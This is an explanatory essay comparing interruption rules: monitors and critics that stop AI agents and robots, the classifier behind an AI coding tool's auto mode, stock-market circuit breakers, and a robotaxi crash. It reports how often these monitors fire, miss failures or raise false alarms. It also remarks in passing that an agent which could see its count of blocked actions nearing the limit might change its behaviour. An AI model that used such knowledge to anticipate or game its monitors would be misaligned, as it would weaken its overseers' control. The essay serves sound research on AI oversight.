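Auto mode's classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in March. By late November it ran on Claude Sonnet 5 by default and had a longer list of actions to block. The 17% and 81% figures describe the earlier version. Most edits inside the project folder still skip the classifier, and Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

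## Experiments on interrupting AI agents and robots

Anthropic's case for auto mode assumes that a mistaken refusal does little harm. Several 2026 experiments with other monitors tested a similar assumption by comparing how agents and robots performed with and without interruptions. Most of these monitors looked for runs likely to fail rather than dangerous actions.

### Interruptions that rescue and interruptions that ruin

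In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) gave three AI agents a critic, a small language model that estimated at each step whether the run would end in failure. Given one step from a run that later failed and one from a run that succeeded, the critic rated the step from the failed run as riskier about 94% of the time. When the estimated probability of failure passed 60%, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or kept the action and added a warning. It could intervene up to three times per run.

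The agents worked on HotPotQA (questions that require combining several facts), GAIA (research tasks that need web browsing and other tools) and ALFWorld (simulated household chores). The last column gives the range across four versions of the system, which paired each of the two responses with either raw or adjusted probabilities.

| Benchmark | Agent | Success without critic | Success with critic |
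|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA (100 tasks) | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 49.7–54.7% |
| | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 66.7–70.3% |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 34.7–38.5% |
| GAIA (30 tasks) | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 8.9–14.5% |
| | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 23.3–31.1% |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 12.2–16.7% |
| ALFWorld (202 tasks) | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 6.9–8.6% |
| | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 13.4–15.8% |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 15.3–16.6% |

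The critic never improved results on the first two benchmarks, and MiniMax lost at least 25 percentage points on both. MiniMax's largest drop was about 34 points, on GAIA. On ALFWorld, where the agents usually failed without the critic, the best version of the critic improved results by 2.8 points for Qwen, 1.1 for GLM and 0.5 for MiniMax. The 2.8-point gain was statistically significant, but it was the best of four attempts, so it probably overstates the benefit.

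Nearly all the harm came from interruptions in the first two steps, when the agent was about to succeed. Qwen was asked for a Cantonese slang term that can mean "ghost man" or a Westerner, and it immediately gave the correct answer, "gweilo". With the critic running, three interruptions led it to give Chinese characters instead of the required English term. Other runs ended without an answer because the agent kept changing its approach until it ran out of steps. For MiniMax on HotPotQA, the share of runs without an answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1%.

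Vasudev and colleagues tried six trigger thresholds between 40% and 90% for Qwen on HotPotQA, and the best gave 54% success, still below the 57% without a critic. Interrupting at random, as often as the critic did, gave 49%, compared with 51% for the critic at its usual threshold. Differences of two or three points on 100 tasks could be due to chance, but if accuracy were the main problem, an accurate critic should have easily beaten random interruption. Even a perfect critic, which interrupted only runs that would otherwise fail, would have raised success by 4 to 8 points.

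Vasudev and colleagues summarise the trade-off with three quantities. Let p be the share of runs that fail without interruption, R the recovery rate (the share of those failures that interruption turns into successes) and D the disruption rate (the share of successes that it turns into failures). Then

change in success rate = pR − (1 − p)D,

which is positive when p > D / (R + D). This is the inequality p > C / (B + C) again, with R in place of the benefit and D in place of the cost, because a rescued run and a ruined run each count as one task.

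They recommend measuring these rates in a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks before using a critic. In their pilot on 50 ALFWorld tasks, Qwen failed 89% of the time, and interruption rescued 12% of the failures (R) and ruined 56% of the successes (D). Interruption still helped because successes were so rare. With these values of R and D, the inequality requires a failure rate above 82%, and the formula gives a gain of 4.7 points.

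A pilot this size can reveal a 25-point loss but can't reliably confirm a small gain. The pilot's percentages are consistent with 150 runs in which interruption rescued 16 that would have failed and ruined nine that would have succeeded. If interruption had no real effect, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 23% of the time.

Some of these changes would probably have happened without a critic, since the same agent can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. Such changes inflate both R and D but cancel out on average in the overall success rate, so the success rates in the table are better evidence than the separate counts of recoveries and disruptions. The paper's pooled counts for MiniMax on HotPotQA and GAIA, 61 recoveries and 62 disruptions, also don't fit its results, because they would have left MiniMax's success rate almost unchanged.

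The critic had 0.6 billion parameters, and a 14-billion-parameter version predicted failure no better. Stronger agents would fail less often, which would lower p and leave less to gain from interruption. They might also cope better with a mistaken warning, which would lower D. The experiment doesn't show which effect would be larger.

### Equal risk, different remedies

Two agent runs can be equally likely to fail but need different responses, because an expert might be able to rescue only one of them. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, measured how often this happens by replaying an agent's run to a chosen point and trying every available option from there: letting the agent continue, handing the task to an expert, or quitting.

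Among ALFWorld runs with a failure score above 0.7, handing over was best in 46% of cases and quitting in 48%. A failure score can't separate these cases, because it predicts only what will happen if the agent continues. Better calibration, which makes stated probabilities match how often failures occur, doesn't help either, because it leaves the runs in the same order of risk. In one test, recalibration cut the error in a confidence score from 0.463 to 0.006 without improving the decisions based on it.

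Whether to intervene depends on the intervention value, which is the expected result of intervening minus the expected result of continuing. Zhang and colleagues trained two monitors with the same inputs and method, one to predict failure and the other to predict how well a handover would turn out. They scored each monitor by how far its choices fell short of the best option, taking into account the downsides of intervening. The average shortfall was 0.51 for the monitor that predicted failure and 0.09 for the one that predicted handover results.

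Those tests used an ideal expert, but in a live test on 300 new tasks, a stronger AI model, GPT-5.4, took over when the monitor triggered a handover. A monitor trained on the results of interventions handed over 35% of the runs, and 45% of all runs succeeded. One that relied on predicted failure handed over 48%, and 37% of all runs succeeded. Fewer interventions gave better results, as fewer treatments did in MADIT-RIT. The first monitor's advantage was small on two sets of reasoning problems, where the only possible intervention was to have the same model check its answer and try again.

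### Restarting a robot from the same moment

Unlike a cardiologist, who can't find out what would have happened to the same patient without a shock, researchers using a simulator can restore the moment before an intervention and try something else. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) did this with simulated robot arms controlled by two AI models, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5.

The researchers saved the complete state of the simulator and the AI model every eight or ten steps. From each saved state they chose to study, they either let the robot continue or ran a fixed recovery routine, in which the arm froze, released any object it was gripping, pulled back and resumed the task. They repeated each choice at least four times with small random disturbances to the arm's movements, and up to 16 times when the result was close. In all, they ran 128,340 branches from 1,562 original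 attempts, 262 of which had failed.

Whether a robot could still recover depended on the response available. OpenVLA-OFT failed 66 times on the harder version of the tasks. Only 14 of those failures had a saved state from which simply continuing would succeed at least half the time. With the recovery routine, 33 did. The routine sometimes did worse than continuing, however. In one set of tests, where the same model was weakened by adding noise to its movements, 50 of 51 failures were recoverable by continuing, but only 43 were recoverable with the routine.

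When a failure was recoverable by continuing, the last chance to save the attempt typically came around step 44 of 220. With the recovery routine, it came around step 64. A monitor that detected lack of progress by measuring how little the arm had moved raised its alarms on failing attempts at step 133 on average, which was often too late to save them.

### How many false alarms a robot can afford

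The researchers also considered the blunter response of stopping the attempt, resetting the robot and starting again. They used the recorded attempts to calculate how much effort this would take, counting a reset as one unit and a typical successful attempt as a tenth of a unit.

If an attempt is going to fail, the robot will need a reset anyway, so stopping early saves only the time left before the failure, S. If the attempt is going to succeed, a false alarm adds a delay H, which is the reset time plus the expected time to complete the task from scratch, minus the time the abandoned attempt still needed.

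Let p be the share of attempts that fail, a the share of those failures that the monitor catches and f its false-positive rate. Per attempt, the monitor saves paS on average and wastes (1 − p)fH. It breaks even when these are equal, so the highest false-positive rate it can afford is

f* = [p / (1 − p)] × (aS / H).

For OpenVLA-OFT on the harder tasks, 13.7% of attempts failed, or 0.159 failures for every success. The lack-of-progress monitor caught 87.9% of the failures, on average 87 steps before time ran out, which saved about 0.090 resets each. Each false alarm wasted about 1.24 resets. The monitor would therefore break even at a false-positive rate of 0.159 × 0.879 × 0.090 / 1.24, or about 1%. The researchers had tuned it to a 5% rate, and on new attempts the rate was 7.25%. Each completed task took about 28% more resources with the monitor than with no intervention. For π0.5, the break-even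 rate was 0.45% and the actual rate was 7.04%.

Even a detector that recognised every failure at the first step would have wasted more than it saved if its false-positive rate exceeded 2.0% to 3.3%, depending on the model. Successful attempts greatly outnumbered failures, and each false alarm wasted several times as much as an early stop could save. The exact exchange rate between time and resets mattered less. The lack-of-progress monitor still wasted more than it saved when the team counted a typical successful attempt as anything from a twentieth to half of a reset.

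Monitors looked much better on standard detection measures than on a comparison of costs. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues compared monitors on several sets of attempts, giving 15 combinations. Five measures of accuracy and timing produced 75 verdicts, 61 of which favoured the monitor. However, no combination showed a clear saving from using the monitor rather than never intervening. The verdicts overlap because they reuse the same monitors and attempts, and failing to show a saving doesn't establish a loss. Still, anyone choosing a monitor by its detection scores would have been badly misled.

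One reason is that every failure in the study was a timeout at step 220, so a score based only on an attempt's length could identify failures perfectly, but only too late to be useful. When the researchers restricted the lack-of-progress monitor to the early part of each attempt, its detection score fell from 0.979 to 0.637, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

False alarms did less harm when they started a gentler recovery routine instead of a reset. The excess cost fell by a factor of 3.1 to 13.4, depending on the monitor. Defibrillators try pacing before a shock for much the same reason. On the two main sets of tasks, however, no monitor clearly did better than never intervening, even with the gentler response. The researchers then chose each trigger threshold to minimise cost. In five of eight cases, the chosen threshold was so high that the monitor never raised an alarm on new attempts.

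Monitors did better where failures were common. In the tests with a weakened robot model, one monitor reduced the number of resets per completed task in three of six evaluations. The largest reduction, 0.043, came when 34% of attempts failed. As the formula implies, a higher failure rate p allows more false alarms.

### Letting evidence build up over a run

A monitor can also wait for evidence to accumulate, much as a defibrillator counts fast beats. In *Learn then Bet*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), most of them at Amazon, developed a way to do this for coding agents. Their monitor checks seven simple rules at every step. One rule fires if the agent has repeated failed actions at least eight times in the last 50 steps. The monitor records a 1 if any rule fires and a 0 otherwise.

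The evidence starts at 1. At each step, the monitor multiplies it by

e^(λx) / (1 − q + qe^λ),

where x is the 1 or 0 just recorded, q is a reference rate of 0.78 and λ, about 0.328, sets how strongly each step counts. With these values, a step on which a rule fires multiplies the evidence by about 1.065, and a quiet step multiplies it by about 0.768. The monitor stops the run if the evidence reaches 100 at any point from step 50 onwards. If a rule fires at every step, this happens at step 73.

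One step on which no rule fires cancels about four steps on which one does, so the evidence grows over time only if rules fire on more than about 81% of steps. This tolerates gaps better than a defibrillator counter that resets, but it still requires persistent signs of trouble.

The formula is based on a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets at each step that a rule will fire, at odds that are fair if rules fire 78% of the time. If the true rate on successful runs is no higher than that, the gambler has no advantage, and the chance of ever reaching 100 dollars is at most 1%. The actual rate of false stops can be higher than 1% because the rules fire more than 78% of the time on some successful runs. The training procedure deliberately allowed about a tenth of successful runs to exceed that rate.

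Chen and colleagues tested the monitor on 120 software-repair tasks from the SWE-bench Lite benchmark, using Ministral 3 8B, a small model that solved 22 of them. The monitor stopped 29 of the 98 failing runs and three of the 22 successful ones, a false-positive rate of 13.64%. With so few successful runs, the true rate could be from about 5% to 33%. Stopping these runs saved 34.46% of the tokens, the units of text that determine the cost of running a model.

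The share of unstopped runs that succeeded rose from 18.3% to 21.6%, but the number of solved tasks fell from 22 to 19. Tokens used per solved task fell by about 24%. Stopping runs is worthwhile if the user can use the saved tokens on other tasks of similar value, but not if the three lost repairs were important. The monitor also missed 70% of failures, so it would be unsuitable as the only protection against a serious failure.

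Two of the stopped runs show why adjusting the limit can't remove every error. One would have failed and the other would have succeeded, but at least one rule fired at every step of both. Their evidence was identical throughout, reaching 100 at step 73. In the run that would have succeeded, the agent had already changed the faulty setting, and a test had shown the correct values. Any higher limit would have delayed both stops equally, at least until the runs' records began to differ. Telling them apart earlier would have required different information, such as whether the tests showed progress.

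The mathematical guarantee covers false stops and missed failures, but not the effects of interventions other than stopping the run, such as giving advice or handing the task to another model. The experiments by Vasudev and colleagues show that these effects can't be assumed.

### A trigger that stays on

A score that accumulates evidence causes a different problem if it never falls. *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (Modgil, 2026) tested a monitor that gave coding agents a score modelled on human frustration. The score rose after errors and other signs of trouble, and the trigger fired whenever the score was at least 0.7. In five recorded runs, the score crossed that level between the 12th and 21st action and stayed above it until the end. This trigger and two related ones fired on 39% to 83% of all actions, so they gave almost no indication of when to step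 in.

Modgil first attributed this to the agents, which seemed never to recover from a difficulty. A later correction withdrew that explanation. The score was supposed to halve about every 150 seconds, but the software set the time between actions to zero, so the score never fell. None of the eight rules that fed the score could lower it either. The firing rates are still correct, but they result from a fault in the monitor and don't show whether the agents recovered.

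Modgil (2026), in *Bistable by Construction*, repeated the test on 20 runs with the decay working. With one second between actions, the score crossed the limit in every run and stayed past it almost constantly. With 60 seconds it crossed in one run, and with 150 seconds in none. The same behaviour could therefore set off a constant alarm in a fast agent and no alarm in one that often waited for human approval. In a test loop with a small model, the typical gap between actions was about 1.5 seconds. Modgil has since noted that a more realistic agent system worked more slowly, and that its shorter sessions never reached the maximum score.

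Modgil tried two remedies. A trigger that fires only when the score first crosses 0.7, and can't fire again until the score drops below 0.5, fired at most three times per run. A monitor whose evidence decays with each action rather than each second gave identical results at every speed. A defibrillator that counts beats works on a similar principle. Neither change shows whether the alarm comes at a good time to intervene.

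People may also disagree about when to interrupt. For Modgil's first study, three trained annotators used the same instructions to mark where someone should have interrupted a run of 56 actions. They marked eight, six and 15 actions, but no action was marked by all three. Their agreement score was 0.047, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. One annotator had to start again after labeling 53 of the 56 actions, apparently because the instructions were unclear.

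A single run can't show how much people disagree in general, but the result is a reason not to train a monitor to imitate one reviewer's judgment of when to intervene. Researchers can avoid this problem by replaying a run with and without an intervention and comparing the outcomes, which doesn't require anyone to judge when the intervention should have happened.

### When failure costs more than time

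All these experiments measured ordinary failures, such as a wrong answer, an unfinished repair or a robot that ran out of time. The robots and household tasks were simulated, and several of the agents were small models. Nobody was at risk, and a failed attempt usually wasted only time or tokens, which strongly favours leaving the system alone.

In the robot study, the acceptable false-positive rate depends heavily on that assumption. If each failure by OpenVLA-OFT also did damage worth one reset, and an alarm came early enough to prevent it, the lack-of-progress monitor would break even at a false-positive rate of about 11% instead of 1%. Its actual rate of 7.25% would then be acceptable. At that actual rate, it would break even if the damage were worth about 0.6 resets.

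The same applies to Vasudev and colleagues' criterion, which gives equal weight to rescuing a failing run and ruining a successful one. If preventing a failure mattered ten times as much as preserving a success, the failure rate needed to justify interruption in their ALFWorld pilot would fall from 82% to about 32%.

Catastrophes should also be much rarer than ordinary failures, which brings the acceptable false-positive rate back down. If one robot attempt in 10,000 would cause damage as bad as 100 resets, preventing that damage would by itself justify a false-positive rate of only about 0.7%, even if the monitor caught 88% of such cases in time.

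## Stock-market circuit breakers: when people react to the threshold

A stock-market circuit breaker is a rule that halts trading automatically when prices cross a set level. Traders know the level and may hurry to sell before prices reach it. The threshold can therefore affect the prices it is meant to monitor, whereas a patient's heart rhythm doesn't depend on the rate limit a doctor has chosen.

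### Two kinds of halt

The United States has one circuit breaker for the whole market and another for single stocks. The market-wide breaker compares the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, with its previous day's close.

| Fall in the S&P 500 | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 13% | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 20% | Market closes for the day | Market closes for the day |

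The 7% and 13% halts can each happen only once a day. A computer checks the index every second, and a single reading beyond the limit is enough to trigger a halt, so there is practically no detection delay.

The second kind, called Limit Up-Limit Down, keeps each stock within a band around its average price over the previous five minutes. According to *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, a US government guide for investors, the band for most stocks extends 5%, 10% or 20% above and below that average. If the price reaches the edge of the band and doesn't come back within 15 seconds, trading in that stock pauses for five minutes. This 15-second detection delay avoids pausing trading in stocks that recover quickly.

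Because the band follows the price, it stops only sudden moves. A stock that lost 1% a minute would stay about 2.5% below its five-minute average, so it could lose a quarter of its value in half an hour without leaving a 5% band. The market-wide rule measures from a fixed point and would catch a slow fall too.

### Limits too low, then too high

American exchanges introduced market-wide halts in 1988, a year after the Dow Jones index of leading shares fell 22.6% in one day. At first, falls of 250 and 400 points triggered the halts, then equal to 12% and 19%. As the Dow rose, a 250-point fall became a smaller percentage, only about 3.9% by January 1997. The exchanges raised the limits to 350 and 550 points.

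Both limits tripped on 27 October 1997. The first halt came after a fall of 4.54%. Trading resumed half an hour later, the Dow lost another 200 points in 24 minutes, and the market closed for the day. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the exchanges, found that the Dow had fallen as far on 11 earlier days since 1945. They saw little sign of a shortage of buyers, the problem that halts are meant to address. In 1998 the exchanges moved to limits of 10%, 20% and 30%. The Los Angeles Times' *SEC Approves New ‘Circuit Breakers’ for Stock Trading* reported a concern that the old limits might cause panic selling.

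The new limits failed in the opposite way, by not halting trading during the "Flash Crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow fell about 9% and rebounded within minutes. Regulators then approved the present limits and the single-stock bands. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which exchanges and trading firms wrote at the SEC's request, compares this history to a pendulum. Each change followed a single bad day, which is very little evidence for choosing a threshold.

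### China's four-day experiment

China began using a market-wide circuit breaker on 4 January 2016. A 5% move in the CSI 300, an index of 300 large Chinese companies, halted trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day. The market closed early on 4 January and again on 7 January, when trading ended within half an hour of opening. Regulators then suspended the rule.

The two limits were so close that after the first halt, with the index down 5%, a further fall of only 2.1% would end trading for the day.

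| Rule | First halt | Closes for the day | Further fall needed after the first halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, afternoon of 27 October 1997 | 4.5% | 7.1% | 2.7% |
| China, January 2016 | 5% | 7% | 2.1% |
| US since 2013 | 7% | 20% | 14% |

China had adopted nearly the same spacing between thresholds that American exchanges had used once and then abandoned. The Working Group writes that setting low limits close together may have added to the selling after the first halt in 1997. An investor who wanted to sell that day had good reason to sell as soon as trading resumed.

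In *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, Wang, Kim and colleagues judge that the halts failed on both days. It's hard to say how much of the fall the rule caused, because nobody can observe the same two days without it.

### The magnet effect

Economists call this rush to sell before a halt the magnet effect, because the limit seems to pull prices towards it. *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (Subrahmanyam, 1994) showed in theory that the prospect of a halt can make traders bring forward their trades, which can worsen the price moves the halt was meant to limit.

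*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) uses a mathematical model to compare a market's behaviour with and without a circuit breaker. During a halt, investors can't adjust their holdings when news arrives, so holding shares into one is risky. As a halt becomes more likely, some investors sell, and the price has to fall further to attract buyers. That brings the market closer to the limit and makes other investors more anxious to sell. In the model, volatility rises sharply near the limit, and large falls become more likely than large gains.

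A simplified calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose the index moves at random, with no tendency to rise or fall. Let x be its distance from the limit and σ the standard deviation of its movement over the rest of the day. Then

chance of reaching the limit = 2Φ(−x/σ),

where Φ gives the share of a bell curve below a given value. If the index is one percentage point from the limit and σ is also one point, the chance is 32%. If fear of the halt raises σ to 1.5 points, it becomes 50%.

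This complicates the inequality p > C / (B + C). A faster heart rhythm raises p, the probability that the danger is real. But in a market with a magnet effect, some of the selling near the limit is a response to the limit itself, so the fall is weaker evidence of trouble. Estimates based on past prices will also understate how often a tighter limit would trip, because traders were reacting to the old limit. An AI agent that could see auto mode's count of blocked actions nearing its limit might change its behaviour too.

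Chen and colleagues tested the model using trades from 2013 to 2020 in E-mini S&P 500 futures, contracts whose price closely follows the index. As the market got closer to the nearest limit, volatility and trading volume rose and further falls became more likely, as the model predicted. The pattern alone can't prove that the limit was responsible, since markets are usually volatile during large falls anyway.

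*The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) describes earlier evidence on price limits as mixed and reports the opposite of the magnet effect in Chinese stocks. Chen and colleagues also found that a circuit breaker can leave investors better or worse off overall. It does more good if much of the trading is irrational speculation, and more harm if investors mainly trade to share risk.

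### Four halts in March 2020

The present American limits first tripped during the market panic at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic.

| Date | Time of halt | Largest fall that day | Fall at close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | 8.0% | 7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | 9.6% | 9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m., one second after opening | 12.2% | 12% |
| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | 9.8% | 5.2% |

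The Working Group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without doing harm, and that the evidence did not support a magnet effect at 7% or 13%. It noted that the index had fallen 6.07% on 11 March without reaching 7%, and that on the halt days the index had continued past 7% and stopped at levels unrelated to either limit.

These arguments are weak. The index's movement after a halt doesn't show whether traders had rushed to sell before it. After the single-stock bands came in, the index fell at least 6% on only five days, and on four of them it went on to fall 7%. Three of the halts came within six minutes of the opening, after futures had fallen by their 5% overnight limit, so overnight news probably accounts for most of those falls.

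The halt on 18 March is a better test because the index fell gradually for about two hours beforehand. In the last few minutes before the halt, traders were still offering to buy and sell about as many shares at the best prices as in January. This is some evidence against the idea that traders rush to sell before a halt, but it comes from only one halt.

The best evidence that the halts helped comes from the World Federation of Exchanges, whose researchers examined detailed trading records from all four. On average, share prices steadied after trading resumed, selling pressure eased and prices became more informative. Traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the halts, the opposite of what a magnet effect would produce. The federation represents exchanges, which have an interest in defending their rules, but its findings address the question more directly than the Working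 Group's do.

There are good theoretical reasons to expect some benefit from trading halts. *Circuit breakers and market runs* (Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter, 2024) compares a spiral of falling prices to a bank run, in which people sell because they expect others to. A pause might interrupt that selling. *Breaking news* (Winkelmann and Yao, 2026) finds that E-mini prices mostly overshoot after major news, so a halt may prevent some trades at prices that soon reverse. It also warns that a halt stops prices from reflecting the real news straight away.

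Calm after a halt does not prove that the halt caused it. Circuit breakers trigger when the market is most turbulent, and some of that turbulence would have passed anyway, just as many of the arrhythmias that defibrillators treated would have ended on their own. In an interview for Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, Hui Chen reported no obvious signs of dysfunction in March 2020 and thought the market would probably have been fine without the halts. Nobody has assigned halts at random, so the evidence on circuit breakers is much weaker than the evidence on defibrillator settings.

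The exchanges kept the 7% limit. The Working Group rejected lowering it to 5% because of the experience with low limits in 1997. The futures exchange CME widened its overnight limit from 5% to 7% to match the limit for shares, and arranged for futures to reopen five minutes before shares so that traders would have some guide to prices.

### When one pause leads to another

On 24 August 2015 the single-stock bands caused a different problem. American shares opened sharply lower, and nearly half the shares held by exchange-traded funds had not started trading on the New York Stock Exchange. These funds hold a basket of investments and trade like a single share. With so many prices missing, traders couldn't tell what the funds were worth, and fund prices fell sharply below their bands.

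InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports that the SEC counted 1,278 trading pauses. Of these, 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products, an average of more than three each, while 80% of such products had none. In testimony summarised in SIFMA's *SEC Investor Advisory Committee meeting*, Eric Noll, who ran the brokerage Convergex, said that market makers, the firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell, often stayed out of the auctions that reopened trading. With few market makers there to steady prices, one pause could lead to another, somewhat as one stopped driverless car can hold up others.

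Later rule changes dealt mainly with how the bands worked at the opening. According to FindKnowDo's *SEC Approves "Limit Up-Limit Down" Plan Amendment to Prevent Trading Pauses*, if a stock had no opening trade, its first band would centre on the previous day's closing price, to prevent pauses that didn't reflect unusual volatility.

Another change stopped the price bands from suddenly tightening at 9:45. The bands had been twice as wide for the first 15 minutes of the day, so a price 7% from its recent average could be inside a 10% band at 9:44 and outside a 5% band at 9:45 without having moved. The Security Traders Association's *LULD Amendment 18 ETF Comment Letter* (2019) acknowledged that narrower bands from the start might cause more pauses before 9:45, but predicted fewer unnecessary ones just after. The SEC approved the change in April 2019, and it took effect on 24 February 2020,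 as the pandemic sell-off began.

### Korea in 2026 and trading by AI

South Korea has a milder measure called a sidecar, which suspends program trading (orders that computers place automatically) for five minutes. For the main KOSPI market, it triggers when index futures move at least 5% from the previous close and stay there for one minute. Ordinary orders and futures trading continue.

The rule has not changed since 2001, but the market has become far more volatile. *Do South Korea's sidecars still serve purpose?* (Im, 2026) reports 49 KOSPI sidecars by late September, compared with 26 in all of 2008, during the global financial crisis. How often the market reaches a fixed limit depends heavily on volatility. If daily moves followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.25%, the index would close at least 5% up or down about once in 16,000 days. With a standard deviation of 2.5%,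 it would do so about once in 22 days. Real markets have more extreme days than a bell curve predicts, so the true difference is smaller, but it explains why Hui Chen advises wider limits in more volatile markets.

The sidecars did not stop the largest falls. *Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high* (Lee, 2026) reports that on 28 and 29 July, selling continued after a sidecar until the market-wide circuit breaker tripped. Critics told Lee that investors may rush to place orders before a sidecar begins, and that orders build up during its five minutes and flood in afterwards. Others blamed an overheated market.

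On 6 November the KOSPI fell more than 8% within three minutes of opening, triggering a 20-minute halt in all trading. The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026) reported that this was the exchange's tenth circuit breaker of the year. A sidecar followed at 9:34, soon after trading resumed, according to Xinhua's *S. Korean stocks plunge over 8 pct amid tech sell-offs* (2026).

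Financial News (2026) found that the KOSPI had risen on the day after nine of 12 earlier circuit breakers. This isn't strong evidence that halts help. If rises and falls were equally likely, there would be at least nine rises in 12 about 7% of the time, and prices often rebound after a steep fall even without a halt.

Automated trading has made the choice of trigger more urgent. In 2024 the International Monetary Fund recommended that regulators and exchanges consider adding or adjusting safeguards, including circuit breakers, for rapid price moves driven by AI. According to the Korean-language news report *올해만 68번 울렸다* (Park, 2026), Korean experts want the exchange to redesign the sidecar for AI-driven trading or scrap it, but the exchange has ruled out scrapping it for now. The United States dropped its sidecar in 1999, after the SEC found that trading halts could interfere with how prices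 are set.

A gentler alternative is to limit prices without halting trading. When the price of a major stock in Hong Kong moves too far from its level five minutes earlier, trading continues for five minutes within a fixed price band. Investors can still sell, so they should have less reason to rush.

Exchanges could also measure something besides price. Im points out that the sidecar has difficulty distinguishing a real disruption from a brief imbalance caused by one large program trade. Hui Chen suggests looking for direct evidence of disorderly trading, which would serve much the same purpose as a defibrillator's discriminator. In the model in *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, a halt triggered by volatility would reduce the magnet effect's harmful side effects, but fast trading programs might learn to anticipate a volatility limit too.

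## Driverless cars that stop themselves: when shutting down is not safe

Whether a driverless car can stop safely depends on where it is and who is near it. A stopped car remains in the road, where other drivers have to avoid it and an ambulance may need to get past. By contrast, when Claude Code's classifier blocks a command, the user's files stay as they were.

When a driverless car can't continue, it tries to reach what engineers call a "minimal risk condition". The term comes from an industry standard and means a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that, despite the name, this state need not be the lowest-risk one available.

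### How a car decides where to stop

Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that ran driverless taxis in San Francisco, used several kinds of stop, which it described in an investigation report released after a serious accident (Cruise, 2024). The car's software checked continuously for faults and ranked them in five levels.

| Level | Fault | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless | Keep working until the end of the shift |
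| 2 | Tolerable fault in a safety system | Finish the trip, under tighter limits if necessary, then return for repair |
| 3 | Reduced driving performance | Pull over at a safe place by the roadside |
| 4 | Partial loss of the main driving system | Slow gradually while steering clear of places such as intersections |
| 5 | Total loss of the main driving system | Stop quickly in the current lane |

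The worse the fault, the less the car drives before it stops. A car with a level 5 fault may stop in a dangerous place because it can no longer be trusted to look for a safer one.

A separate system handled collisions. It estimated how badly someone might be hurt, partly from what the car had hit and which side made contact. After some collisions the car braked and stayed where it was. After collisions the software rated less severe, it moved to the outermost lane to get out of traffic.

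The software could start any of these stops by itself. Cruise had remote staff in Arizona who could connect to a car, but nobody supervised each car continuously. Firefighters or police at the scene could speak to the remote staff through the car and ask them to keep it still. An operating company can also order its whole fleet to park, and a regulator can withdraw permission to drive.

### The Cruise car that pulled over with a person underneath

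On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, and the impact threw her in front of a Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car hit her, ran over her and stopped. It then pulled forward about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 miles per hour, dragging her underneath. She was seriously injured.

| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian |
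| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car starts sending steering and braking commands |
| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 miles per hour |
| 1.78 | It stops |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect |
| 5.8 | The software registers a fault in the wheels' movement |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good |

Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, traced the second movement to a mistake about where the car had hit the pedestrian. The collision system relied on the position of nearby objects just before impact. The car's laser sensors detected only her raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact. The car therefore pulled over instead of making the emergency stop that a frontal impact would have triggered.

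The software also no longer classified her as a pedestrian, but this didn't affect its response, because it treated anything that wasn't a vehicle as a possible person. A map error did contribute. The car was already in the outermost lane, where it was supposed to stop, but the map misplaced the lane's edge, so the software searched for a stopping place further on.

The car stopped dragging the pedestrian because of a monitor meant for another purpose. The pedestrian's body resisted the car's movement, which made one rear wheel turn differently from the others, and the software treated the mismatch as a fault. Koopman notes that the car might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet. The case is a good argument for having a second, independent signal, although this one took about four seconds to stop the pullover and another three to bring the car to rest.

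Exponent calculated that the car would have missed the pedestrian if it had begun braking when she landed in its lane, 0.78 seconds before impact. Its first braking command came about half a second after she landed, when it had covered roughly 14 of the 21.5 feet between them. To miss her, the software would have had to react instantly or brake earlier because of the collision in the next lane. Exponent doubted that a reasonable human driver could have avoided her. Koopman argues that the car should have treated a pedestrian stranded in the path of another vehicle as a warning. A lower threshold for braking might therefore have prevented the first injury or made it less severe, but it would also have made the car brake more often for people who were in no danger.

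The dragging is a different problem because the software had already detected a collision. A more sensitive detector would not have prevented it, but a different response could have. The harm came from an action meant to protect people, as it did in MADIT-RIT when pacing turned some harmless rhythms into dangerous ones.

Koopman recommends that a car which has hit something should wait briefly for remote staff before it moves. In this case, staff connected within five seconds, and one of them, watching slightly delayed video, saw the pedestrian thrown onto the hood. By then the car was already moving. The pullover lasted seven seconds, so a person who connected partway through would have had very little time to understand the video and stop the car.

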